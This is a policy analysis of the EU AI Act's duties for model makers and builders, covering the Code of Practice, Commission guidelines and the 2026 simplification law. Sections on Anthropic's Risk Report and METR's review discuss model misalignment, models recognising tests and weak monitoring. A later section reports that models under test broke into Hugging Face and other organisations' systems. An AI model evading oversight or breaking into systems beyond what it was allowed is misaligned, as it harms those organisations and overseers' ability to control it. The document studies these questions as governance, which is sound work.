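The model contains no data about real companies, so its value depends on how well its assumptions fit them. The most important assumption is that customers pay for safety. If they did not, the maker would have invested nothing in it, and a minimum could not make it invest less. The assumption is reasonable for a bank that wants an AI model to keep its clients' data secret. It fits the hiring tool less well, because the employer is the customer but an unfair score harms the applicant. An employer that cares little about unfair rejections won't pay much to prevent them, so even a weak rule for the builder may help in that case.

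A second assumption is that the builder can supply whatever safety the maker leaves out by spending enough. In practice, the builder can work around faults in the training data but cannot fix them. If the maker neglected those faults, the builder might be unable to comply at any price and would have to leave the market. The maker would then lose a customer, which gives it a reason not to cut safety too far. In that case, useful products might disappear, but a more dangerous product would be less likely.

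The game also has only one maker. A real builder that received a careless model could switch to a competitor's, and this is probably the best objection from those who want to regulate only the use. How much switching helps depends on how expensive it is and on whether builders can tell a careful maker from a careless one before they sign a contract. The harmful range also shrinks, to minimums between 0.45 and 0.50, if the maker keeps only a fifth of the revenue.

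Finally, the regulator in the game can measure safety exactly and punish every breach. No real authority can measure the safety of a hiring tool on a single scale, so nobody knows whether the EU's high-risk requirements are above or below the level of safety the market would have delivered without them. If they are well above that level, the model predicts that they raise safety even without duties for the maker.

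The result is therefore a warning specifically about combining weak rules for builders with no rules for makers. It counts against the 2021 proposal and Article 52a if their high-risk rules would have been weak in practice. It is less relevant to the current law, since the AI Act imposes duties on both and the makers' duties already apply. Anyone who proposes cutting makers' duties while keeping builders' duties in place should at least have to explain why makers would not do less as a result.

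### What companies disclose when they can choose

Competition can discipline a careless maker only if builders can see what that maker has done. Since 2023, researchers at Stanford University and elsewhere have measured how much makers disclose. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored 13 companies on 100 yes-or-no indicators. Of these, 34 concern the resources used to build the model, such as data and computing, 30 concern the model itself, and 36 concern its distribution and use. The team includes some of the researchers who compared ten providers with the draft AI Act in June 2023.

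They asked the companies to report on themselves. For six that did not (Alibaba, Anthropic, DeepSeek, Midjourney, Mistral and xAI), they gathered the information by hand, with help from AI agents whose findings they checked.

The average score was about 41 out of 100, down from 58 in 2024 but above the 37 recorded in 2023. IBM scored 95, the highest in the index's history, while xAI and Midjourney scored 14. Mistral was also in the bottom group, having lost more than two-thirds of its previous score. Meta's score fell by half and OpenAI's by 14 points. Companies disclosed least about their training data, their training compute, and the use and effects of their models. Most published the results of many safety and capability tests, but often without enough detail for an outsider to repeat them. None adequately disclosed how far its training data overlapped with the tests, which matters because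 a model can do well on questions it has already seen.

Part of the fall from 58 to 41 may reflect changes in the index. Wan and colleagues replaced many of the indicators in 2025 and added companies that had never taken part. Much of the earlier rise came from companies disclosing new facts in the reports they wrote for the index. But some companies did withdraw information. AI21 Labs published its model's training compute (6 × 10²³ FLOP), energy use and carbon emissions in 2024 but none of these in 2025, although its overall score was among the best.

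The other side can point to the three highest-scoring companies, IBM, Writer and AI21 Labs, which sell mainly to businesses. This suggests that customers who need information can get it without a law, at least from suppliers that compete on trust. But the middle group, which includes Google, OpenAI and Anthropic, averaged only 36. If a customer such as the builder of a hiring tool prefers a model from that group, it has to accept what the company chooses to publish or negotiate for more. Wan and colleagues think the large companies want to avoid a very low score but have little reason to aim for a high one, and they do not expect market forces to improve disclosure on many of the most opaque topics.

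Developers of open models are not reliably more transparent. IBM and AI21 Labs averaged 81 on transparency, but DeepSeek, Meta and Alibaba, whose open models are far more influential, averaged 30. A builder can download and test one of these models without learning what went into it. Publishing a model's parameters therefore does not replace documentation, which weakens the case for exempting open-source developers from the duty to write it.

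The index measures public disclosure, but the AI Act requires makers to prepare most of their documentation only for the AI Office and builders, so a company with a low score may still comply fully. The index also cannot show what the Act achieves. Companies that signed the EU's Code of Practice scored slightly higher than those that did not, but companies that were already more open may have been more willing to sign. The model duties had applied for only four months when the index appeared, and the Commission could not fine anyone until a year after they took effect.

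### An outside review of one company's safety case

Transparency is of limited use if the tests are poor. The most detailed recent evidence on this concerns Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, which regularly reports on the catastrophic risks of its own models. Part of its 186-page *Risk Report* (August 2026) deals with misalignment, the possibility that a model pursues aims its developer did not intend. Anthropic argues that its models are unlikely to have strong hidden abilities, that the misalignment it knows of will probably do little harm, that it would very probably have noticed severe misalignment throughout a model, and that its safeguards would be likely to prevent a catastrophe in many of the remaining cases. It also lists ways this could be wrong, such as models recognising tests more often than the company believes.

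METR, a non-profit organisation in California that tests advanced AI models, examined that part of the report in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026). The reviewers read the internal version but had no other access to Anthropic's evidence, and they describe their review as relatively lightweight. Anthropic could have vetoed the review or removed parts of it but did neither, and METR made only minor changes in response to the company's comments.

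The reviewers' best guess was that Anthropic was right that the risk was low as of July 2026, mainly because the models' abilities were still limited. They had much less confidence in the safeguards and the training, and called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". They also doubted that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk if there were one. Examples that appeared only in the internal version led them to believe the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

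This supports self-regulation to some extent, since a company gave critics access and they agreed with its main conclusion. But an argument based on models' limited abilities weakens as models become more capable. The public version also made the monitoring look better than it was.

METR's other reviews follow a similar pattern. In May, METR (2026) found that Anthropic's February report did not adequately support its conclusion about the risk that automated research speeds up the development of more dangerous AI. METR expected the company to revise the public text in response. METR received much more internal data for the August report. In *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), it again agreed that the risk of catastrophe was low, but considered it plausible that the July models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

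*Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that Anthropic told the public that AI was speeding up its research significantly, "but not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version, its central estimate was just under two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely to be too high than too low, but found it plausible that the true figure exceeded two. Readers could not judge this for themselves. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, to keep confidential information from helping other developers.

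That is a legitimate reason to keep evidence from the public, but a much weaker reason to keep it from an authority bound to secrecy. A legal duty to show such evidence to the AI Office could allow scrutiny while keeping the evidence confidential. Under voluntary review, the company decides who sees what, and an evaluator that wants to be invited back has some reason to be tactful, though METR's published criticism shows little sign of this.

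Those who favour relief can point out that Anthropic disclosed much more than it had to, as Zvi acknowledges in *Anthropic Risk Report*. Anthropic admitted, for instance, that agents with access to sensitive resources had run without monitoring or restrictions. Companies may become less candid if every such admission can lead to an investigation and a fine. This risk is serious, and a regulator could reduce it by treating a prompt and honest report as a reason for leniency. Leniency does not help with companies that admit nothing, and the low scores in the transparency index suggest that there are several.

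One company's reports cannot show what the industry would do without legal duties. Anthropic, which is among the companies that invited outside scrutiny, wrote these reports after the AI Act's model duties had begun to apply and when California already had a transparency law for the largest developers. It had also already committed to the Code of Practice, which Meta had declined to sign, according to PPC Land. No comparable group of leading companies operates without legal duties, so there is no clean test of self-regulation. The Act would not necessarily have led to a review like METR's either, because Article 55 lets companies evaluate their own models.

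## 2025: The Code of Practice and the guidelines on who is covered

The AI Act states the duties of model makers in general terms. For example, makers of the most capable models must ensure "an adequate level of cybersecurity protection", but the Act doesn't define "adequate". Two documents from July 2025 supplied most of the detail. The Code of Practice describes what a maker can do to comply, and the Commission's guidelines explain which companies count as makers. Neither is binding law, but much of the cost and benefit of the duties depends on them.

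### What a maker gains by signing

A maker can comply with the Act without signing the Code. According to the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025), the AI Office will mainly check whether signatories keep their commitments, and the Commission may count those commitments in their favour when it sets a fine. A maker that has not signed must explain how its own measures meet the Act, for instance by comparing them with those in the Code. It should also expect more requests for information and access to its models.

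The guidelines suggest that a maker that signs the Code may still have to prove in a dispute that its measures are good enough. A presumption of conformity would oblige the authorities to assume that a maker complies unless they can show otherwise. The guidelines reserve that presumption for harmonised standards, which are technical standards developed at the Commission's request, and describe the Code as a temporary tool until such standards exist. Hacker and colleagues, however, write that signatories who follow the Code benefit from a "presumption of conformity", and *Regulating AI Agents* takes the same view.

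The European Commission also promised signatories that for the first year, until 2 August 2026, the AI Office would treat those that had not yet implemented every commitment as acting in good faith. This promise was worth less than it might seem, because the Commission could not fine any model maker during that year. Digital Watch's *GPAI Code of Practice creates legal uncertainty for non-signatories* reports that Barry Scannell and Leo Moore of the law firm William Fry still saw enough difference in treatment to question how voluntary the Code is. GovAI's *Managing Biological Risks from General-Purpose AI Models under the EU AI Act* adds that the Code informs how the Commission assesses the methods of makers that have not signed.

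The Code of Practice is very different from the code of conduct that France, Germany and Italy proposed in 2023. A company that refuses to sign still has all the duties in the Act and can still be fined.

### Three chapters for two groups of makers

The Code has three chapters. The transparency and copyright chapters are for every maker of a general-purpose model. The safety and security chapter is intended only for makers of models with systemic risk, although other makers may sign it. The Act presumes systemic risk in models trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP.

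Under the transparency chapter, a maker keeps its model documentation up to date and gives the relevant parts to builders, according to the Future of Life Institute's *AI Act Documents*. Under the copyright chapter, the maker adopts a copyright policy and takes steps against output that infringes copyright. A maker that qualifies for the open-source exemption needs to follow only the copyright chapter.

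The safety chapter is much longer and has ten commitments. Its chairs, independent experts whom the Commission appointed to lead the drafting, say in a statement published with the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter* that they wrote it for only about 5 to 15 companies. Epoch AI's count of 12 developers above the threshold is within that range. But the chairs warned that hundreds of models might exceed 10²⁵ FLOP within a few years, and asked the Commission to raise the threshold, add capability tests or make classifications quicker to contest. Their warning is good evidence for some relief because they wrote the duties. A company with an unremarkable model above the threshold would have to follow procedures intended for the leaders in the field.

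### What changed between the drafts and the final text

The code took nine months and three public drafts to write. *Key Considerations on the third draft of the GPAI Code of Practice*, an unsigned submission in the German parliament's lobby register, called parts of the third draft "overly complex, inflexible, beyond AI Act requirements" and asked for simplification. *Mapping Industry Practices to the EU AI Act’s GPAI Code of Practice* (Stelling, Yang and colleagues, 2025) compared that draft's 16 safety commitments with what leading AI companies already did or promised. The final text has ten safety commitments.

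Drafters can merge commitments, so the lower number does not show that the work shrank by the same proportion. The reporting rules give a better idea of the compromise. Lobbyists wanted makers to update their risk reports only after a major change in a model's risk. Under the final text, a maker must update the report on its most capable models at least every six months. The maker can skip an update if the model's abilities and behaviour have not changed, if a more capable model will replace it within a month, or if the model is about as safe as one the company has already assessed.

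Small companies also got some of what they had asked for. ACT (2024), an app developers' association, had asked for measures for small and medium-sized companies and for ready-made templates. The final safety chapter provides simpler ways to comply and possible exemptions from some reporting for these companies and for "small mid-caps", the next size up. This will probably help few companies, because hardly any small company can afford to train a model above the threshold, though a young laboratory with rich investors, few staff and little revenue might qualify.

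The most important dispute was over which risks to list. Hacker and colleagues report considerable tension during the drafting over whether systemic risk should mean mainly extreme dangers or give equal weight to fundamental rights. A wider definition would have protected more people from harm that is already occurring, but it would have made makers' costs harder to predict. Hugging Face's *EU AI Act*, a comment on the first draft, argued that companies would spend so much effort on extreme risks that they would neglect risks with stronger evidence.

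The final text requires every signatory to assess four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control over the model; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. The same appendix still includes fundamental rights among five broad types of risk, but Hacker and colleagues find almost no trace of them in the list of four. A signatory whose model gives lower scores to applicants from one language background could complete all four compulsory assessments without looking for that fault. The narrow list relieves makers of more work than the special terms for small companies do, and it most harms the applicants who are rejected.

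### Who signed and who refused

More than two dozen companies had signed the code by December 2025, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026). They include OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and Amazon, as well as Mistral and Aleph Alpha, the two companies at the centre of the 2023 campaign against binding rules. The Wikipedia article *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* reports that, as of January 2026, xAI had signed only the safety chapter, while Meta and the Chinese developers had not signed any of the code.

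xAI said in July 2025 that it supported AI safety, but called the copyright rules an overreach and other parts of the Act and the Code harmful to innovation. Under the guidelines, a company that leaves out a chapter loses the benefits of signing for that part. xAI therefore has to find another way to show that it meets the duties on documentation and copyright.

PPC Land's report on the guidelines also covered Meta's refusal to sign the Code. Joel Kaplan, the company's head of global affairs, said that the Code created legal uncertainty for developers and went far beyond the Act. The second complaint has some basis, because the safety chapter describes board committees and chief risk officers, for example, which the Act does not mention. But the chapter is voluntary, and a maker may use other methods. The complaint about uncertainty is weaker, because a company that refuses the Code knows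 less about what the Commission will accept.

Refusal also has few immediate consequences for Meta's older models. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice*, makers have until 2 August 2027 to bring models released before 2 August 2025 into compliance. That includes Llama 3.1 405B. Under the guidelines, makers need not retrain such models to undo past actions if this is impossible.

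By the summer of 2026, signatories had to show how they were keeping their commitments. On 31 July, two days before the Commission could begin imposing fines, Daws (2026) reported in *OpenAI aligns safety practices with EU AI Act's GPAI Code* that OpenAI had described how its safety, security and transparency work followed the Code.

### Who answers for systemic risk inside a company

Commitment 8 of the safety chapter concerns the people responsible for systemic risk. It shows what a general legal duty to "assess and mitigate" means for a company's staff. For example, a company that plans a model with 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP of training compute must notify the Commission. It must then approve a safety framework, which describes how it manages systemic risk, within four weeks of the notification and at least two weeks before release. The framework must explain how the company divides four responsibilities.

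| Responsibility | Task | Usual holder | In a small or medium-sized company |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Oversight** | Supervise how the company manages systemic risk | A committee of the supervisory board, or an independent body | One board member may take the main responsibility |
| **Ownership** | Manage the risks and the response to incidents | Executives who run research or products | The same |
| **Support and monitoring** | Carry out risk assessments and monitor how the risks are managed | An executive, such as a chief risk officer, who does not run research or products | One executive, with no stated bar on also running research |
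| **Assurance** | Tell the board whether the process is adequate | Head of internal audit, with outside help where appropriate | The board reviews the process itself from time to time |

Suppose tests before release show that the model can help plan a cyberattack. The head of research is responsible for the risk and must reduce it to a level the company has defined as acceptable. The chief risk officer, who has no product to launch, monitors the work. Internal audit reports on the process to the board, and a board committee oversees all of this. The board must also make sure that these people have enough staff, money, information and computing power.

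The company sends the AI Office a report on the model by the release date, redacted only where national security law requires it. If the Office believes the company is acting in good faith, the full report can come up to 15 business days later, provided the company sends an interim version first.

If thieves later steal the model's parameters, the head of research manages the response. The company must send the AI Office a first report within five days of learning that its model was involved, an update at least every four weeks, and a final report within 60 days of resolving the incident. The first report is due within two days for serious disruption of critical infrastructure and within ten days for a death.

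The most useful part of this arrangement is the rule that the chief risk officer must not also run research or products, because an executive whose success depends on launching the model has a reason to play down a bad test result. The easier terms for small companies don't repeat this rule, so a small company could save a salary by giving one person both jobs, but it would lose the main safeguard.

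The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) is a detailed legal reading of Commitment 8. It identifies the division of responsibilities as the part that most needs clarifying, compares it with practice in other safety-critical industries and gives makers a checklist. The paper was published on 28 October 2026, almost three months after fines became possible. A company that followed its own reasonable reading of the commitment before publication would have a fair argument for leniency.

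Even with clear responsibilities, each company still decides how much risk to accept, because it sets and justifies its own limits. GovAI finds that makers have considerable discretion over how they evaluate, document and report biological risks, which makes results hard to compare. *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices Behind Frontier Labs’ Safety Claims* (Martino Lena, 2026) makes a similar criticism of the whole system. It proposes a public classification of the choices behind a safety claim, such as what counts as a conclusive test and when to stop testing. Makers would have to disclose these choices but could still make them freely. This would probably improve the system and add little burden, although disclosure alone would not stop a company from setting its limits too high.

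### When a model counts as general-purpose

To count as general-purpose under the Act, a model must show "significant generality", but a small developer can't easily tell whether its model does. The guidelines therefore say that a model is probably general-purpose if its training compute exceeds 10²³ FLOP and it can generate text or speech, or turn text into images or video.

The Commission chose 10²³ because it is roughly what developers use to train a model with a billion parameters on a large amount of data, a size the Act's recitals treat as a sign of generality. With the formula from the Act's other compute threshold, a billion-parameter model reaches the line at about 17 trillion tokens:

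6 × 10⁹ × (17 × 10¹²) ≈ 10²³ FLOP

Orrick's *Guidelines on the Scope of the Obligation for GPAI Models* (2025) shows that the figure was 10²² in the consultation draft. The Commission explains in a footnote that the draft had relied on several models that universities and non-profits had trained only for research, and that these did not represent the models the Act should cover. With the tenfold increase, the makers of many small models did not have to argue that they were exceptions. Even so, The Stack reported that Epoch AI had identified at least 201 models above 10²³ FLOP in July 2025, and another 126 that might be above it.

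Exceptions are possible in both directions. A model trained with 10²⁴ FLOP is not general-purpose if it can only transcribe speech, play chess or compose songs, while a smaller model with unusually broad abilities can be. These exceptions are sensible, but the developer of a borderline model still has to judge whether it is general-purpose, and the Commission or a court may disagree.

The guidelines also specify which compute counts toward the 10²⁵ threshold. Lobbyists had asked the Commission to exclude the compute used to generate synthetic training data, arguing that companies could not track it. The Commission included it unless the data are publicly accessible. If a company generates 100 examples and trains on the best ten, it must count the compute used to generate all 100. However, a company that trains a small model on a large model's answers does not have to count the compute used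 to train the large one. The recitals had left this open, and the rule considerably eases the burden on makers of distilled models.

Estimates may also be off by 30 per cent. A maker that reports 8 × 10²⁴ FLOP could have used as much as 1.04 × 10²⁵ and unknowingly passed the threshold for systemic risk.

### When changing a model makes a builder its provider

The Act does not specify how much further training, or fine-tuning, makes a builder the provider of a new model. Under the guidelines, a builder becomes a provider only if it significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. The indicative threshold is fine-tuning that uses more than a third of the original model's training compute. This rule does not apply to the original maker, whose later versions all count as the same model.

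Take a model trained with 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP and a hiring-tool builder that fine-tunes it with 10²³ FLOP.

one third of the original: (3 × 10²⁵) ÷ 3 = 10²⁵ FLOP

the fine-tune as a share of that limit: 10²³ ÷ 10²⁵ = 1%

The builder is far below the limit, so it has only the duties for its hiring tool. If the model has 405 billion parameters, 10²³ FLOP is enough to train it on 41 million CVs of a thousand tokens each. The builder would need over four billion such CVs to become a provider.

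If a builder does not know how much compute the original maker used and cannot estimate it, the guidelines set the limit at a third of the lowest compute figure for the original model's class. That figure is 10²⁵ FLOP for a model with systemic risk and 10²³ FLOP for any other general-purpose model.

| Original model | Limit for the builder | Does a fine-tune of 10²³ FLOP make it a provider? |
|---|---|---|
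| **Systemic risk, trained with 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP** | 10²⁵ | No |
| **Systemic risk, compute unknown** | 3.3 × 10²⁴ | No |
| **No systemic risk, trained with 6.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP** | 2.1 × 10²⁴ | No |
| **No systemic risk, compute unknown** | 3.3 × 10²² | Yes |

The last two rows could describe the same model. A builder that can't find out how much compute was used to train the original model may therefore become a provider through a fine-tune that would otherwise have been far too small. Training compute is among the facts that makers disclose least, so a maker's secrecy can create work for its customers. A builder that knows the number of parameters and training tokens can avoid this by estimating the compute itself.

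The extra work is modest for an ordinary model. The new provider documents only its own changes, and its copyright policy and training summary need to cover only the data it added. If the original model poses systemic risk, the new provider must notify the Commission and take on the full safety duties. The Commission admits that few modifications currently reach the limit.

Most builders therefore avoid a second set of duties, which is reasonable for a company that only adapts a model to its customers' vocabulary. But compute is a poor measure of what a change does. Someone can remove the safety training from an open model with a tiny fraction of the compute needed to reach the one-third threshold. The Commission could still treat that person as a provider because of the change in systemic risk, but they couldn't tell that from the numerical test.

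A builder can also become a provider without changing the model. This happens when the maker supplies the model outside the EU and clearly rules out any use in the EU, but the builder still puts it into a product for the EU market. The law firm Weil advises US makers that want to avoid the Act to write this exclusion into their contracts. The exclusion resembles the disclaimer in the Council's Article 4c, except that the duties pass to the builder instead of disappearing. The builder would then have to document a model that another company trained, possibly without access to the necessary records.

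### A protein model outside the rules

ESM3 is a family of models for designing proteins. A user supplies part of a protein's sequence, structure or function, and the model fills in the rest. Anyone can download the smallest version, which has 1.4 billion parameters. The two larger versions are available only through the developer's service, which has safety filters.

*The Case for ESM3 as a General-Purpose AI Model with Systemic Risk* concludes that the Act does not meaningfully regulate models like ESM3. The Act itself is ambiguous about whether ESM3 is covered, since it has more than a billion parameters and can do many different tasks within biology. The guidelines exclude it because they require a model to generate language or to turn text into images or video, and ESM3 produces proteins. They also list models of "physical systems" as an example of models that are not covered.

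The paper assigns the smallest version 1.07 × 10²⁴ FLOP and 771 billion training tokens, but the usual formula gives a much lower figure:

6 × (1.4 × 10⁹) × (771 × 10⁹) ≈ 6.5 × 10²¹ FLOP

The published figure is probably for the largest version, which has 98 billion parameters. If so, the version anyone can download fails the compute test as well as the language test.

The paper assesses the danger by dividing a biological attack into seven steps, from the intention to the release of a pathogen, and concludes that ESM3 could make four of them easier. It bases this judgement on the model's documentation and acknowledges that no experiment has confirmed it. It also cites researchers who doubt that current biological models add much to the risk, because an attacker would still need materials, a laboratory and skill. The paper argues convincingly that the law has a gap, but its case that ESM3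 is dangerous is weaker.

The paper proposes four remedies. The Commission could read "generality" more broadly and designate ESM3 as a model with systemic risk, or it could drop or widen the language test in the guidelines. Lawmakers could amend the Act so that a model need not be general-purpose to be designated. The EU could also use other laws, such as its export controls. The paper recommends designation together with new guidelines, which would be fastest. An amendment would be easier to defend in court, because designating ESM3 under the current Act stretches the word "general-purpose" to cover a model that works only with proteins. None of the four remedies would do much about copies of the small model that people have already downloaded.

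### Models that a company keeps for itself

The duties begin when a maker places a model on the EU market. The guidelines count a model used only inside the company as on the market if the internal process is essential for a product or service for others, or affects the rights of people in the EU. An employer that trained its own general-purpose model and used it to rank job applicants would therefore have a model maker's duties. Weil says the Act generally does not apply to other internal models.

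This became a practical question in July 2026, when OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face's systems. OpenAI wrote in its technical report that an "internal-only research model had the broadest confirmed role in the incident" (quoted in Andrš 2026, *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It*). Andrš argues that companies cannot assume models they keep in-house are outside the Act, and points out that AI companies increasingly use such models to develop new AI.

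*Internal Deployment in the EU AI Act* (Pistillo, 2025), a memorandum for Apollo Research, sets out four ways to read the Act as covering internal use and tests them against the Act's exceptions. The most difficult exception covers AI that a company develops and uses solely for scientific research and development. A laboratory could say that a model qualifies if it only helps staff design better models. The argument is weaker if the same model also writes code for the company's products, because research is then no longer its sole purpose. Even so, the model may not be "essential" to those products, since the company could presumably still write the code without it.

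A model that a company intends to release is easier to classify. Under the guidelines, its lifecycle begins at the start of the main training run. The safety chapter requires continuous risk assessment throughout that lifecycle, so a signatory must consider risks from internal use before release. The gap concerns capable models that a company never plans to sell. These may have fewer safeguards than a public product and more access to the company's own systems.

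*The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* (Herbosch, 2026) argues that the Act required OpenAI to report the Hugging Face break-in, but that future incidents of this kind may not be covered. An exemption from reporting would be hardest to justify for internal models, because outsiders can notice when a public model misbehaves, but the AI Office may depend entirely on the company to tell it about an internal one. The Commission could reduce the doubt by stating in its guidelines when a model used for AI research counts as essential to a company's products.

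## November 2025 to December 2026: Simplification of the AI Act and the start of enforcement

In November 2025, four months after the Code and the guidelines appeared, the Commission proposed amending the AI Act. The proposal, the Digital Omnibus on AI, mainly offered relief to providers of high-risk systems, such as the builder of the hiring tool. Model makers kept their duties, and the Commission gained the power to enforce them on 2 August 2026, as the 2024 Act had planned. It soon had a difficult first case, because models being tested at OpenAI and Anthropic had broken into other organisations' systems.

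### Late standards and a postponed deadline

The high-risk duties were due to start on 2 August 2026. According to the European Commission's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2025), the guidance and the technical standards builders would use to comply were not ready, and member states were late in naming the authorities and assessment bodies. The Commission warned that starting on time anyway would raise costs and slow innovation.

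The Commission therefore proposed that the duties begin some time after it had confirmed that standards or other support were available, and in any case by a fixed final date. It expected the whole package to save between €297.2 million and €433.2 million.

The Commission did not carry out an impact assessment because it considered the changes "technical in nature" and said the requirements would stay the same. That reasoning is hard to accept for the postponement. The savings estimate counts administrative costs but not the harm to applicants whom a faulty tool rejects during the delay.

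The negotiations to postpone the Act's high-risk duties nearly ran past the date those duties were due to start. The Council of the European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a note to member states' ambassadors, records that the trilogue of 28 April ended without agreement. The Parliament wanted to exempt some or all AI-enabled products from most of the Act and leave them to the laws for each sector, which nearly every government opposed. They eventually agreed to do this only for machinery. Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 entered into force on 27 July, six days before the high-risk duties would have started.

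Under the final text, the duties start on 2 December 2027 for the uses the Act lists, such as hiring, a delay of 16 months. They start on 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices, a delay of 12 months. These fixed dates are easier for companies to plan around, but if the standards are late again, builders will have to comply without them.

The delay also lets more tools qualify for a lasting exemption. Under Article 111, the Act applies to high-risk systems already on the market only if their design changes significantly after the duties start. Under the recitals, if the builder sells even one copy of its hiring tool before 2 December 2027, it can keep selling the same design to private employers without meeting the high-risk duties. Tools intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030. A builder that relies on someone else's language model may lose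 the exemption, because updates to that model can change how the tool scores applicants. The regulation does not specify whether a new version of the model counts as a significant change.

### What smaller companies gained

The amendments extend several concessions to small mid-caps, which are companies just above medium size with fewer than 750 staff. These companies may now use a simplified form for a high-risk system's technical documentation, and their quality management need only be proportionate to their size. The European Parliament and Council reason that small mid-caps grow quickly but struggle with paperwork much as smaller companies do.

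Their maximum fines fall as well. Take a small mid-cap with a turnover of €100 million that breaches the high-risk duties:

3% × €100 million = €3 million

The 2024 text capped the company's fine at the higher of two amounts, €15 million. The cap is now the lower amount, €3 million, but it is still €15 million for a breach of the model duties.

The Parliament and the Council trimmed some of the relief the Commission had proposed. If a provider considers its system exempt from the high-risk category despite its use in a listed area, it must still register the system, but with fewer details. Companies must also still support their staff's understanding of AI, a duty the Commission had wanted to shift to governments.

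Since 2 December 2026, the regulation has also banned companies from selling AI systems intended to make child sexual abuse material or realistic sexual images of identifiable people without their consent. The ban extends to general image generators that can foreseeably and repeatedly produce such material and lack adequate safeguards. The simplification law therefore created new work for some companies that offer general-purpose systems.

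### Whether any model duty changed

The adopted text on EUR-Lex, the EU's online law database, makes 43 numbered changes to the AI Act. None amends the articles that classify general-purpose models and set out their makers' duties (Articles 51 to 55) or the articles on enforcing those duties. A few changes to other parts of the Act still affect model makers.

| Rule | 2024 Act | After the amendments |
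|---|---|---|
| **Documentation, information for builders, copyright (Article 53)** | Every maker, with exceptions for open source | Unchanged |
| **Safety duties (Article 55)** | Makers of models with systemic risk | Unchanged |
| **Fines for model makers (Article 101)** | From 2 August 2026 | Unchanged |
| **Code of Practice (Article 56)** | Commission could give a code general validity in the EU | Commission publishes an assessment of whether the code is adequate |
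| **Written agreement with the builder of a high-risk system (Article 25)** | From 2 August 2026 for listed uses; not on the Act's list of duties that carry fines | From 2 December 2027 for listed uses; names suppliers of AI models; fines of up to €15 million or 3% of turnover |
| **Use of sensitive personal data to find and correct bias (Article 4a)** | Providers of high-risk systems | Model makers too, where strictly necessary |
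| **Machine-readable marking of AI-generated content (Article 50)** | From 2 August 2026 | From 2 December 2026 for systems already on the market |

The change to Article 25 matters most for the hiring tool, because a model's maker will risk a fine if it refuses to sign the written agreement. But the tool's builder has to wait 16 months longer for that agreement, and it needs the information before December 2027 to prepare its own documentation. Article 53 already requires model makers to inform builders, but that duty covers less.

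Article 4a removes a legal obstacle to testing models for bias. A maker that wants to know whether its model treats applicants of different ethnic origins equally may need data on ethnic origin, which EU law strictly protects. The maker may now use such data, under safeguards, if synthetic or anonymous data would not be enough. The article expressly creates no duty to test for bias.

The recitals also address the dispute over what a maker gains by signing the Code of Practice. They state that codes "do not grant a presumption of conformity", contrary to what Hacker and colleagues had written.

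### Why the relief went to builders

In 2021 and 2023, governments had tried to spare model makers and leave the duties with those who built and used the applications. In 2025 the Commission did the reverse. Its official reason fits the high-risk duties much better than the model duties, because builders were still waiting for standards, whereas model makers already had the Code and the guidelines. The model makers' duties had applied since August 2025, and the year without fines had in effect been their grace period.

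There was probably a political reason too. The heaviest model duties apply to a small group of mostly American companies, while the high-risk duties apply to banks, hospitals, manufacturers and software firms across Europe. A government that wants to help European business therefore gains more by easing the high-risk duties. Draghi had also called for a pause to the high-risk rules.

In July 2025, the heads of more than 40 European companies, including Airbus, ASML and Mistral, signed an open letter asking for a two-year pause in AI Act duties, including those for general-purpose models. Only four months earlier, Mistral's chief executive had described EU regulation as workable. The Commission refused, and the duties for general-purpose models started on time. A pause would have helped Mistral's larger American competitors at least as much as it helped Mistral.

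Until December 2027, the maker of the model behind a hiring tool therefore has duties under the Act, while the tool's builder has no high-risk duties. In the game that Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari studied, a rule for the maker alone raised safety, so their warning about weak rules for builders does not apply here. Applicants are still poorly protected, because the duties on an ordinary model do not require a test for unfair scores, and the delayed high-risk duties would have dealt with that problem most directly.

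### One supervisor for the model and the chatbot

The 2024 Act gave the AI Office a role where one company makes both a model and the system built on it. The amendments make the Office the only supervisor of such systems, and of systems built on a model from another company in the same group. The Office also supervises AI systems that are part of a very large online platform or search engine.

If OpenAI sold a hiring tool built on its own model, the AI Office would supervise OpenAI. National authorities would supervise an independent builder of a similar tool, and the employers that use either one. Having one office supervise both the model and the tool built on it makes sense for investigations, since a fault may come from either. It may also give companies that build on their own models an advantage, because they deal with a single office while an independent builder may deal with authorities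 in several countries.

The Commission's proposal excluded only AI in regulated products from this central supervision. How to divide the work was still one of five open questions a week before the last trilogue. The final text also excludes systems for critical infrastructure and the courts, and certain systems provided by police, border authorities and financial institutions. National authorities remain in charge in these cases, according to *Digital omnibus on artificial intelligence*, a summary by the Slovenian regulator AKOS. Governments run or closely supervise most of these areas themselves.

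Member states also limited the Commission's discretion. The Commission had wanted to define the AI Office's powers over systems later, in implementing acts, but the Council's negotiating text put those powers into the law itself, as does the final regulation. The AI Office can inspect business premises, make a company's promises binding and impose daily penalties. It must notify the national authority before it takes a system off that country's market. A national authority that suspects a breach can ask the AI Office to act, and the Office must answer within four months.

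That is a long wait if a chatbot is causing harm, and whether the AI Office can shorten it depends on its staff. The Commission estimated that the new tasks would need 53 full-time posts, 15 of which it could fill by reassigning people. The final regulation requires "adequate resources" but gives no number. By October 2026, the Commission faced criticism over the pace and resourcing of its enforcement, according to *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112* (Uuk, 2026).

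### From a question to a fine

The Commission's powers over models are separate from its powers over systems. It can proceed in four steps, which the AI Office carries out.

1. It requests documents and information (Article 91). The request must give a purpose and a deadline, and the maker must answer.
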